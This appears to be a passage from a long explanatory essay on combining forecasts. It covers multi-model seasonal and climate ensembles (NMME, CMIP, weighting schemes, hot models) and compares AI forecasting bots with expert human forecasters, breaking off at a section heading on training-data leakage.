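El Niño might supply the signal, and chaotic weather the rest. In a perfect model, each run $f_i$ would be the same signal plus random variation as large as the real one. An overconfident model has two faults. A shift $\varepsilon_\beta$ moves all its runs together, and the runs vary too little around their shifted centre:

$$f_i=\mu+\varepsilon_\beta+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \operatorname{var}(\varepsilon_i)<\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon_x)$$

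Suppose the real temperature varies around the signal with a standard deviation of 1°C. Each model's runs are centered away from the signal by a shift with a standard deviation of 0.8°C, and they vary around that center with a standard deviation of 0.6°C. A user of one model would expect errors of about 0.6°C but get errors of 1.28°C, and the model's 95% intervals would contain only about 64% of outcomes. Pooling models whose shifts are independent reduces the error and raises the share of outcomes that fall within the intervals.

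| Models pooled | Typical error of the centre (°C) | Standard deviation of the forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging the models cancels their shifts, which moves the centre of the forecast towards the signal. Disagreement between the models also widens the forecast, as in any linear pool. With enough models, the forecast becomes calibrated.

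Adding a worse model can therefore improve a forecast, even when an agency knows for certain which model is better. Suppose the second model's shifts are larger, with a standard deviation of 1.1°C. The expected CRPS, the score that WIS approximates, is 0.79 for the better model and 0.94 for the worse one. Pooling them with equal weight gives 0.71, an improvement of about 10% on the better model.

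The gain disappears if the models are already calibrated. Their shifts are then zero and their spread is right, so they all give the same distribution, and pooling only adds runs. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller concluded that a pool can beat its best member only if the members are overconfident, and found the same pattern in DEMETER's temperature forecasts. Weigel and Bowler (2009), in *Comment on 'Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill'*, qualified this after revising the model in two ways. In one version, combining calibrated forecasts could also help, but they argued that this version suited forecasts of days to weeks, and that the other, which showed no such gain, was better suited to seasonal forecasts.

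For a weaker model to improve the combined forecast, its weakness must also come from overconfidence. A model that can't simulate El Niño misses the signal itself, and Weigel expects that adding it to models that can would make the forecast worse.

Shared faults also limit the gain. If the models' shifts have a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of models would leave a typical error of 1.18°C and a forecast standard deviation of 0.78°C, so the pool would still be overconfident.

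### Combining several models or correcting one

A forecasting centre could correct its own model's overconfidence instead of paying to run other models. Widening the forecast alone isn't enough, because its average would still be shifted away from the right value. Recalibration therefore multiplies the model's average by one factor and its spread by another, both chosen from hindcasts. For an overconfident model the first factor is usually below 1, which pulls every forecast towards the long-run average. This reduces the effect of the shift but also removes part of the signal. *Seasonal Ensemble Forecasts* (Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller, 2009) compared recalibration with pooling several models. Pooling can cancel the models' shifts and keep the signal, but only if the shifts are independent.

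Suppose the signal in the example above also varies by 1°C from year to year. The best first factor for one model is then 0.61, so a forecast of 1°C above average is reduced to 0.61°C above average. The table gives each method's expected CRPS, assuming many runs per model and perfectly known factors.

| Forecast | Independent shifts | Shifts correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, uncorrected | 0.79 | 0.79 |
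| Pool of two | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Pool of seven | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| One model, recalibrated | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pool of seven, recalibrated | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Perfect knowledge of the signal | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Three models are enough to beat one recalibrated model if their shifts are independent, but if the shifts are correlated, even an unlimited pool would not beat it, scoring 0.69. Real models are often closer to the correlated case. Weigel reports that model errors are often highly correlated and that a recalibrated single model is in many cases as good as a multi-model forecast or better. Combining models and recalibrating is best in either column, and several studies of real forecasts support this.

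Recalibration and weighting both need many past seasons. Weigel describes a test on summer temperature forecasts from the ECMWF and UK Met Office models. An equal mixture beat both models, and weights based on 40 years of hindcasts did better still. With less than 20 years of hindcasts, the weighted mixture did worse than the equal one.

Higgins, Du and Smith (2018), in *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting*, studied the same problem with four imperfect models of a simple chaotic equation, for which they could generate as many past forecasts as they liked. With 2,048 past forecasts, the weights given to the models hardly changed from one sample to another. With 40, they varied widely, and useful models often got little or no weight. The equation is far simpler than the climate, but a seasonal centre also has only about 40 past forecasts to work with.

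### The North American Multi-Model Ensemble

Unlike DEMETER, which tested past seasons, the North American Multi-Model Ensemble (NMME) has issued forecasts every month since August 2011. *A Decade of the North American Multimodel Ensemble (NMME)* (Becker, Kirtman and colleagues, 2022) reviews its first ten years. The NMME began with seven models from five US centres. The organisers fixed the grid, the delivery date and the hindcast years. To encourage variety, they left everything else to the modellers. According to ECMWF, a similar European service combines forecasts from eight centres in Europe, North America and Japan.

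NMME's membership has changed often, and sixteen models took part in its first decade. In 2012 two Canadian models joined and three older American ones left. The new set of six had fewer runs in total than the original seven, but its hindcasts of surface temperature were substantially better. Later upgrades improved temperature forecasts again but hardly changed rainfall forecasts. Using several models also protected users from missing forecasts. A few monthly forecasts were one model short because of computer trouble or a government shutdown, but none had fewer than five.

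In March 2016, after a strong El Niño, most of the models predicted that the Pacific would keep cooling. Two predicted that El Niño would continue, which forecasters doubted because El Niño rarely occurs two years running. Both took their starting conditions from the same reconstruction of the ocean and atmosphere, and that reconstruction had a large false cold patch beneath the surface of the tropical Atlantic. After staff at the US weather service corrected it, the forecasts became realistic. The two models agreed because they shared faulty data, and the error was easy to spot only because the other models used different data.

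An error that all the models share is harder to notice. Becker, Kirtman and colleagues counted how often NMME's average temperature forecast for North America fell in each of three categories, defined relative to 1982–2010, from 2011 to 2020.

| Category | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | 65% | 48% |
| Near average | 30% | 30% |
| Below average | 5% | 22% |

The forecasts are too warm, but the right number of them fall in the middle category. If averaging many models had made them too timid, too many would fall there. In the warmer half of the year, the ensemble almost never predicted a cold month. One possible cause is that the models warm too fast over much of the United States. Subtracting each model's average for 1982–2010 removes a constant bias but not an error in the trend, which keeps growing after 2010. The models also warm the tropical Pacific too fast at longer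 horizons. Their forecasts of sea temperature there several months ahead have become less accurate over the decade, although the models have improved in other ways.

### Machine-learned models

A machine-learned weather model learns from past weather instead of solving physical equations. If its errors differ from those of physics-based models, it should be a useful addition to an ensemble even if it is overconfident. In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025) tested GenCast, which Google DeepMind built for forecasts of up to about two weeks. They ran it from 1 November to the end of February for each winter from 2004 on, and compared 20 runs of it with 20 runs of SEAS5, ECMWF's physics-based seasonal model. GenCast can't simulate the ocean, so they assumed that unusually warm or cold sea temperatures on 1 November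 would stay that way all winter.

SEAS5 was better than GenCast in the tropics, where its temperature forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with the observations, against 0.62 for GenCast. In the northern middle and high latitudes, the two were close, at 0.28 and 0.25. GenCast did better over the Andes, the Rockies and the Alps. It also did better on the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European winters, with a correlation of 0.37 against 0.25. With only about twenty winters, each of these two correlations has a standard error of about 0.2, so GenCast's lead on the oscillation could easily be chance.

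GenCast was more overconfident than SEAS5, and it was strong in some places where SEAS5 was weak. By the argument above, that makes it a promising member of a multi-model ensemble. But Antonio and colleagues compared the two models without combining them, so their results don't show how much GenCast would improve a combined forecast.

*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) tested weather forecasts that combined the UK Met Office's physics-based ensemble with either ECMWF's physics-based ensemble or its machine-learned one. The spread of the blend with the machine-learned ensemble matched its actual error more closely, which the study attributes partly to errors that complemented each other. Seasonal models may not behave the same way, because they depend far more on the ocean.

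For forecasts a few weeks ahead, machine learning has so far done well at correcting physics-based models. In *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026), the average of many runs of ACCESS-S2, Australia's physics-based seasonal model, beat several machine-learned weather models in the third and fourth weeks, though those models had been designed for shorter forecasts. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) instead used machine learning to recalibrate ECMWF's ensemble. Recalibration tripled the ensemble's skill at forecasting rainfall, which had been low, and turned its temperature forecasts from worse than the long-run average to better. In ECMWF's real-time competition in 2025, forecasts recalibrated this way beat a physics-based multi-model ensemble, as one would expect if the physics-based models shared much of their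 error.

Machine-learned models may share errors too. GenCast was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces with its own forecasting model. Several members trained on ERA5 could repeat its faults, much as two of NMME's models repeated the faults of their shared starting conditions in 2016. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* suggests that a blend may benefit from models that don't depend on ECMWF's data.

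## Long-range climate projections from models that share code

A seasonal forecaster finds out within months whether a forecast was right, and can test a model on about 40 past seasons. Climate scientists who estimate the temperature at the end of the century can do neither. They have to decide how much to trust several dozen models, many of which share code, long before anyone can score them.

### The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project

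Most of the evidence comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres run the same experiments on their own models and share the results. Each model simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Each experiment sets the model's inputs, such as the greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions since 1850, or a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The project's sixth phase, CMIP6, supplied the models for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments.

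Climate centres run their models on scenarios of future emissions. SSP2-4.5, for example, is a middling path on which human activity traps an extra 4.5 watts per square metre by 2100. As with the COVID-19 scenario hub's projections, nobody can score the results directly if actual events, in this case emissions, differ from the scenario.

Like the US COVID-19 hub, CMIP is open to outside contributors. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, note that its third phase generally accepted results from any centre willing to take part, and that some centres sent several versions of one model. Nobody chose the models to cover the range of plausible climates.

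For years, researchers usually combined climate models through "model democracy", which weights every model equally. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) write in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* that this approach assumes the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around reality, and that their range represents the real uncertainty. They argue that, strictly speaking, none of these assumptions holds.

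### Why the average matches today's climate so well

The main evidence for weighting the models equally was that their average reproduces today's climate well. In its 2013 report, the IPCC compared 42 models with observations of many climate variables. The average beat more than half of the models on every variable and often beat all of them.

Averaging guarantees part of this, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the members' average squared error. Beating every member takes more. Rougier (2016), in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error*, explains it by splitting each model's error into two parts. Model $i$ has a constant bias $\mu_i$, so that it is too warm everywhere, say, and it also has local errors with a variance of $\sigma^2$ that differ from place to place. If the local errors are independent between models and there are many places, the average of $k$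 models beats model $i$ when

$$\bar\mu^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}<\mu_i^2+\sigma^2$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average bias. Suppose ten models have local errors of about 2°C and biases that average 0.8°C. The multi-model average has a typical error of 1.0°C, while even a model with no bias has a typical error of 2°C. The average can therefore beat every model even if the biases don't cancel, as long as they are small compared with the local errors. Rougier suggests that they would be small if modellers tune their models more to get the overall level right than to remove large local errors. If the biases averaged 3°C, the multi-model average would have a typical error of 3.1°C and would do worse than any model with a bias below 2.3°C.

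Rougier simulated 42 models over only 22 regions to see whether the result held with so few. When the biases were small, the average beat every model at least 94% of the time. When all the biases were larger, some models beat the average, but it still did much better than the median model.

The local errors of real models aren't independent. Pennell and Reichler found that the error patterns of two climate models typically have a correlation between 0.2 and 0.6. With a correlation of 0.4, the average in the example above would have a typical error of 1.6°C instead of 1.0°C. It would still beat the unbiased model, though by a smaller margin, so Rougier's explanation still holds.

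Christiansen (2018), in *Ensemble Averaging and the Curse of Dimensionality*, explains the same result by geometry. He treats a map of the climate as a single point in a space with one dimension for each place, and assumes that the observed climate and every model are independent draws from the same distribution. Over thousands of dimensions, chance differences even out, so every draw lies at almost the same distance from the centre, and the lines from the centre to any two draws are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, each model is then about √2 times as far from the observations as the centre is. The average of many models lies near the centre, so its error is about 29% smaller than any model's. Weather forecasts for more than ten days ahead fit this account, as the ensemble average beats almost all of the members, with close to 30% less error.

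The same geometry means that the average doesn't resemble any of the models. *Modelling Complexity* (2011) compares models' simulations of winter weather patterns in the northern mid-latitudes. The average was close to the observed state, but hardly any of the models were. If half the models simulate a rain belt too far north and half too far south, the average has two weak belts that no model simulates. Rougier therefore warns against using the average as input to regional models, because averaging possible climates may not produce a possible climate.

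### Why a good match today doesn't establish skill in 2100

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cited tests of seasonal forecasts and simulations of the present climate as evidence that the average of independent models should beat its members, but neither tests a projection for 2100.

The present-day result would hold for almost any target. In the blog post *why multi model mean is so good* (2010), the climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves point out that the average of the models also estimates the climate of Mars better than the individual models do. In their example, one model predicts 1 and 3 for two variables, another predicts 3 and 1, and the true values are both 0. The average, 2 and 2, has a total squared error of 8, while each model has 10. Both models are too high on both variables, so the average does better without any errors cancelling. The average of today's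 models will have the same advantage in 2100, but that doesn't limit how large its error can be.

The ensemble mean's advantage is also smaller for global warming in 2100, the projection that matters most. This is one number rather than a map of thousands of values, so the argument from high-dimensional geometry doesn't apply. If the true warming were one more draw from the same normal distribution as the models' projections, about 35% of the models would on average be closer to it than the ensemble mean is.

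Knutti and colleagues give several reasons why climate projections can rarely be tested on the past. A researcher could try to predict 2020 using only data up to 1990, but the earlier record is short and variable, and thirty years may be too little for the effect of greenhouse gases to stand out. Modellers have also already used the data since 1990 to develop their models. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of models predicted temperature significantly better than the whole ensemble. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) concludes that nobody has shown that a good match to the historical record implies skill in predicting the future climate.

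### Shared code and the effective number of models

Writing a complete climate model takes a large team many years, so centres borrow components from one another. In 2011, Masson and Knutti grouped models with similar output into a family tree, and in 2013 Knutti, Masson and Gettelman did the same for models from the fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP5).

Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) traced how climate models are related through shared code in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*. According to Eos, their genealogy covers 167 models, 114 of them from the third, fifth and sixth phases of CMIP. They focused on code for atmospheric physics, especially clouds, because it probably contributes most to the disagreement about how much the planet will warm. They found 12 main families, whose members often have similar climate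 properties. An ensemble that weights every model equally therefore gives more influence to a family whose code many centres have borrowed.

Pennell and Reichler estimated how many independent models the third phase contained. They compared 24 models with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, for 1979 to 1999. They mapped each model's errors and found that the maps had much in common. For rainfall, the correlation between a model's error map and the average error map ranged from 0.52 to 0.81.

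They then removed the average error pattern from each map and measured the similarity that remained. One of their methods takes the correlations between every pair of maps and calculates the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of that table, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent pattern. The effective number is

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

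The formula gives 24 for 24 unrelated models, whose eigenvalues are all 1, and 1 for 24 identical models, which have one eigenvalue of 24 and the rest zero. For the real models it gave about 7.5, and a second method gave about 9. Another model would have added only 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with 4.2% for an independent one. Nine pairs of models were significantly correlated, and the documentation showed that models this similar came from the same centre or shared parts of their code. But similarity extended well beyond these pairs, because the models also use similar methods and resolutions.

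When Pennell and Reichler kept the average error pattern, the eigenvalue method gave only three or four effective models. This lower figure is more relevant to averaging, which can't remove shared errors, but even it is probably too high. If every pair of 24 models had a correlation of 0.4, the eigenvalue method would give 5.1 effective models because it squares the correlations, while the usual formula for the error of an average would give 2.4. On the other hand, part of the shared pattern may come from faults in the observations, which would make every model look wrong in the same places.

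These figures describe errors in simulating today's climate, and shared code may matter less for projections of global temperature. IPCC (2021) describes a test that treated any two models from the fifth phase as one if they shared an atmosphere or an ocean component. This changed the average and range of projected global warming over the century by much less than 0.1°C, but it substantially affected how far the models seemed to agree about changes in El Niño.

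### Two readings of the spread

The 33 models that ran SSP2-4.5 for the sixth phase projected 2.0°C of warming on average between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100, with 90% of the projections between 1.4°C and 3.0°C. The conclusions we can draw from this range about actual warming depend on how the models relate to reality.

One reading assumes that each model's projection equals the true warming plus an independent error, so the average gets closer to the truth as more models join. A range of this width implies a standard deviation of about 0.5°C. Dividing by √33 gives the average a standard error of 0.09°C and a 90% range of about 1.9°C to 2.1°C. With 100 such models, the warming would be known to within a tenth of a degree. Knutti and colleagues call this assumption problematic because it makes the range far too narrow when there are many models. Using an effective number of 8 instead of 33 widens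 the range only to about 1.7°C to 2.3°C, and it would still shrink as independent models joined.

Annan and Hargreaves argued for another reading, in which the truth and the models are all draws from the same population. The real climate could then lie anywhere in the range that the models cover. Adding models makes the edges of that range clearer but doesn't narrow it, so the 90% range stays at about 1.4°C to 3.0°C. Researchers can test this reading on today's climate. If it is right, the observations should be equally likely to take any rank among the models, rather than usually falling outside them or always in the middle.

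That test can't rule out an error that appears only in a warmer world, and all the models may lack the same process. The IPCC therefore treats the range even more cautiously. In its 2013 and 2021 reports, it used expert judgement to give the span that contains 90% of the models, by default, only about a two-in-three chance of containing the truth. For a normal distribution, this amounts to assuming that the real uncertainty is about 1.7 times as wide as the spread of the models.

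### Weighting for accuracy and independence

Knutti and colleagues proposed a formula that gives less weight to models that match observations poorly and to models that resemble others in the ensemble. For an ensemble of $M$ models, the weight of model $i$ before scaling is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

$D_i$ is the model's distance from observations, usually the root-mean-square difference over several variables, and $S_{ij}$ is the distance between models $i$ and $j$. The numerator falls as the model gets further from observations. The denominator is roughly the number of copies of the model, close to 1 for a model unlike any other and 2 for each of two identical models, which halves their weights. The constants $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ set the scales on which the two distances affect the weight. The weights are then scaled to add up to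 one.

In a hypothetical example, models A, B and C project warming of 4.8°C, 5.0°C and 3.0°C. A and B share most of their code and are only 0.1 apart on the measure of distance between models, while each is 1.0 from C. A and B are both 0.5 from the observations and C is 0.6. Both constants are 0.5.

| Weights based on | Model A | Model B | Model C | Combined warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.3°C |
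| Match to observations only | 38% | 38% | 24% | 4.4°C |
| Similarity only | 26% | 26% | 49% | 4.0°C |
| Both | 31% | 31% | 38% | 4.2°C |

Model C is the least accurate but gets the largest weight under the full formula, because it is the only one of its kind. The formula's two parts have opposite effects here, and the result is close to the plain average. The gap between the weighted and plain averages widens as a family of models grows. If ten more near-copies of A and B joined, the plain average would rise to about 4.8°C, but the weighted average to only about 4.3°C.

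The formula penalises similar models regardless of why they are similar, so it would penalise the models of two teams that independently got the climate right. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little in practice, because even good models are much further from the observations than copies are from each other.

To choose $\sigma_D$, they treated each model in turn as if it were the real climate and used the weighted others to predict its future. About 90% of these stand-in realities should fall inside the 90% range. With a $\sigma_D$ below 0.37, too few did, because the weights rested on too few models. But a model's near-copies predict it well, which made the test too easy. Using one model per institution raised $\sigma_D$ to 0.57 and made the projected ranges about 20% wider. The test also can't reveal an error that all the models share, because the stand-in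 realities share it too.

Knutti and colleagues applied the weighting method to September Arctic sea ice. Treating all models equally is hard to defend here because some simulate almost no September ice today, while others simulate more ice in 2100 than satellites measure now. The unweighted range for 2100 was too wide to be useful. The weighted models projected a nearly ice-free September by 2100 on a medium emissions path, with a range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres.

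### Hot models

The sixth phase made equal weights much harder to justify. A model's equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet warms in the model, once temperatures settle, after carbon dioxide doubles. In its 2021 report, the IPCC judged that the real value is probably between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a 90% range of 2°C to 5°C, based on physical understanding, warming since the 19th century and evidence from past climates. But 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the fifth phase, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022). Very sensitive models also tended to reproduce past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested had trouble simulating the last ice age.

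The IPCC responded by replacing the raw average for global temperature with an equal-weight average of two sets of percentiles. It got the first by quantile averaging the results of three published studies, each of which had adjusted the models' projections to fit observed warming. It got the second by running a much simpler climate model with the sensitivity range it had judged plausible. The table shows warming between 1850–1900 and 2081–2100, with 5–95% ranges in brackets.

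| Scenario | Number of models | Raw average | IPCC assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 (lowest emissions) | 11 | 1.5°C (1.0–2.2) | 1.4°C (1.0–1.8) |
| SSP1-2.6 | 30 | 2.0°C (1.3–2.8) | 1.8°C (1.3–2.4) |
| SSP2-4.5 | 33 | 2.9°C (2.1–4.0) | 2.7°C (2.1–3.5) |
| SSP3-7.0 | 26 | 3.9°C (2.8–5.5) | 3.6°C (2.8–4.6) |
| SSP5-8.5 (highest emissions) | 32 | 4.8°C (3.6–6.5) | 4.4°C (3.3–5.7) |

The central estimates fell by 0.1°C to 0.4°C and the upper ends by up to 0.9°C, while the lower ends hardly moved. The IPCC gave the narrower ranges a 90% chance of containing the actual warming, compared with its usual two in three for the raw model range. For 2100, the assessed warming was 0.2°C to 0.7°C below the raw average, depending on the scenario.

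These differences can change a policy conclusion. Under SSP1-2.6, 58% of the models projected more than 2°C of warming at some point in the century. The IPCC judged that passing 2°C was unlikely under that scenario, which it defines as a chance of at most one in three. A government that counted models would have concluded that the scenario probably misses the 2°C target, while the IPCC's assessment implies that it probably meets it.

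The warming record also helped to set the sensitivity range, so the two halves of the IPCC's estimate aren't independent, and their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The record is still more relevant to projections than a general match to today's climate, because a model's past warming depends largely on how strongly it responds to rising greenhouse gases, and that response also drives its future warming.

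The IPCC's assessed figures covered only global temperature and sea level, so researchers studying regional rainfall or heatwaves still had to use the raw models. In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and colleagues urged these researchers to stop using the plain average, and in Carbon Brief they explained two simpler approaches. One is to drop any model whose transient climate response (its warming when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled) is outside 1.4°C to 2.2°C. This removes about 40% of the models, and the average of the rest closely reproduces the IPCC's global figures. Screening on equilibrium sensitivity works about as well but removes 60%.

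The other approach keeps every model but compares them at the same level of warming rather than in the same year. To study a world that is 2°C warmer, a researcher takes each model's results from the years when that model reaches 2°C, whether that is 2040 or 2070. Models that warm too fast can then be included without exaggerating how soon that world arrives. Policymakers still need a separate estimate of the date, and the speed of warming can affect conditions at 2°C.

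### Objections to weighting

Some scientists object to discounting the hot models. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues replied to the comment in a letter titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (2022). *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) argues that such models are still useful for studying what would happen if sensitivity turned out to be very high. Hausfather and colleagues agree that hot models suit the study of unlikely but severe outcomes, but they object that there are too many of them, which pushes up the average. The IPCC called the warming in these models very unlikely but not impossible. A planner should therefore discount them when making a best estimate but keep them when designing a dam to survive the worst plausible case.

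A broader objection is that nobody knows how to turn a model's match with observations into a weight. Knutti and colleagues concede that a model can be good at simulating rainfall and bad at projecting temperature, and they recommend choosing performance measures separately for each quantity projected. Even relevant measures can mislead. For its 2013 report, the IPCC chose five models to project Arctic sea ice, partly by how well they matched past trends. Later work showed that natural swings in the ice could explain much of the match. Models that happened to lose ice at the right time got credit for luck, as COVID-19 models did after a few good weeks.

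Knutti and colleagues reply that equal weighting is also a choice, and a poor one when some models are clearly unsuitable or the ensemble is full of near-copies. They argue that weights unrelated to real skill are close to random and do little harm if there are many models and no small group dominates. An ensemble with an effective number of three or four models may not meet those conditions. The IPCC's 2021 report concluded that no universal, robust weighting method exists and that expert judgement is still necessary.

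Decision-makers can also avoid weighting the models. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) describes a rule called minimax regret. A policy's regret under a model is how much worse it does than the best policy under that model, and the rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a town can build a low sea wall for $1 million or a high one for $3 million. Under a moderate model both walls hold, so building the high one wastes $2 million. Under a hot model the low wall fails and the flood costs $10 million, leaving the town $8 million worse off than if it had built the high wall. Under this rule the town builds the high wall, since its largest regret is $2 million rather than $8 million. No one has to say how probable the hot model is, but someone still has to decide whether to include it, because without it the town would build the low wall.

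### The seventh phase

The next set of models is now in preparation. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a short list of mandatory experiments and an optional set intended to inform the next IPCC report. Centres qualify by running the mandatory experiments, so the ensemble will again consist of whichever models they choose to submit.

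Several changes will make the models easier to judge. Centres should now run the experiment that quadruples carbon dioxide for 300 years instead of 150, which gives a better estimate of a model's sensitivity. Simulations of the past will run to 2021, seven years longer than in the sixth phase, and Dunne and colleagues expect the longer record to make comparisons with observations more informative. More models will also calculate the carbon dioxide in the air from emissions instead of taking the concentration as given, so the projections will include uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. According to the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, the highest emissions scenario is lower than before, but warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

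Better measurements of each model won't fix errors that nearly all of them share. Dunne and colleagues report that the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly while the east has cooled slightly, the opposite of what the models show on average. Observed trends in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean are at or beyond the edge of the sixth-phase models' range. The Pacific pattern affects clouds, and therefore how fast the whole planet warms. If the eastern Pacific's cooling is temporary, models that match past global warming may do so partly for the wrong reasons, and weights based on that match would favour them. Dunne and colleagues hope that finer resolution and a better treatment of ocean eddies and melting ice will bring the models closer to the observed pattern.

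## How similar the errors of AI forecasters are, and what combining them gains

Climate centres borrow code from one another because a complete model takes years to write. AI forecasters have even more in common. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue any text it receives, and only a few companies make the best ones. The effects of this overlap are easier to measure than in climate science, because many of the events these systems forecast happen within weeks.

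### AI forecasters and expert humans in 2026

A forecasting bot usually searches the news about a question, passes the results to a language model and asks it for a probability. Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast public events, has run tournaments since 2024 that compare bots with its Pros, forecasters it selects for their records. Both sides answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the score. If the team of the ten best bots gave a probability of $p_b$ to what happened, and the team of ten Pros gave it $p_P$, the bots' score is

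$$100\,\ln\frac{p_b}{p_P}$$

A score of 0 means the bots and the Pros tied. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, relative to the probability the Pros gave it.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Probability given to the outcome, relative to the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
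| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. In spring the two teams shared only 99 questions, and the 95% interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been slightly better than the Pros or noticeably worse. Even so, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

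Another test, *ForecastBench* (2024), uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet. In its first round, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on 200 questions. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute also says that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

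Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current market price with each one. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that by 11 August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. A bot can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the price. Bots that do so will also repeat the market's mistakes, so combining them with one another gains little.

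Live competitions provide more direct evidence. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus's open summer competition. Those standings were provisional, and de Neufville works with a company that builds forecasting bots.

### How bots sample and average

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different probabilities for the same question. Its search may also return different articles. Most developers average out some of this variation. Metaculus's own bots send a model the same prompt, about thirty lines long, five times and submit an aggregate of the answers. The system from the company Cassi, which led ForecastBench in July 2026, collects forecasts from several models, then has another language model read their reasoning and settle on a final probability.

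Different developers often rely on the same model. Of the bot makers who answered a survey after the spring tournament, the ten with the best results all used one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, version 5.2 or later, in their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. A team of ten bots may therefore contain much the same model ten times, with different searches and prompts. Similarly, the COVID-19 teams fitted different models to the same case counts.

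### The silicon crowd of 2024

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known test of an ensemble of language models, which were much weaker then. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the researchers gave twelve models 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They asked each model three times, within 48 hours of the question opening, and took the median of all the answers. They scored forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

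| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the twelve models' scores | 0.23 |
| Median of the twelve models | 0.20 |
| Median of the human crowd | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.15 |

The crowd of 925 people and the crowd of models did about equally well, but 31 questions are too few to show that they are equally good. The researchers could rule out only differences larger than 0.08, which is more than the gap between the score of the models' median forecast and the score for always answering 50%.

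The ensemble beat its average member by about 12% but lost to GPT-4, the best member in hindsight. A user might have picked GPT-4 beforehand, since it was one of the leading models of the time. However, an earlier study by Schoenegger and Peter Park had found it no better than always answering 50%, and with so few questions, its lead over most of the other models could have been luck.

The models also shared a bias that no average of the twelve could have removed. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened.

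In a second experiment, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast and asked them to revise their own. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median gave better scores than the revisions did, 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

### Outcomes that leak into the training data

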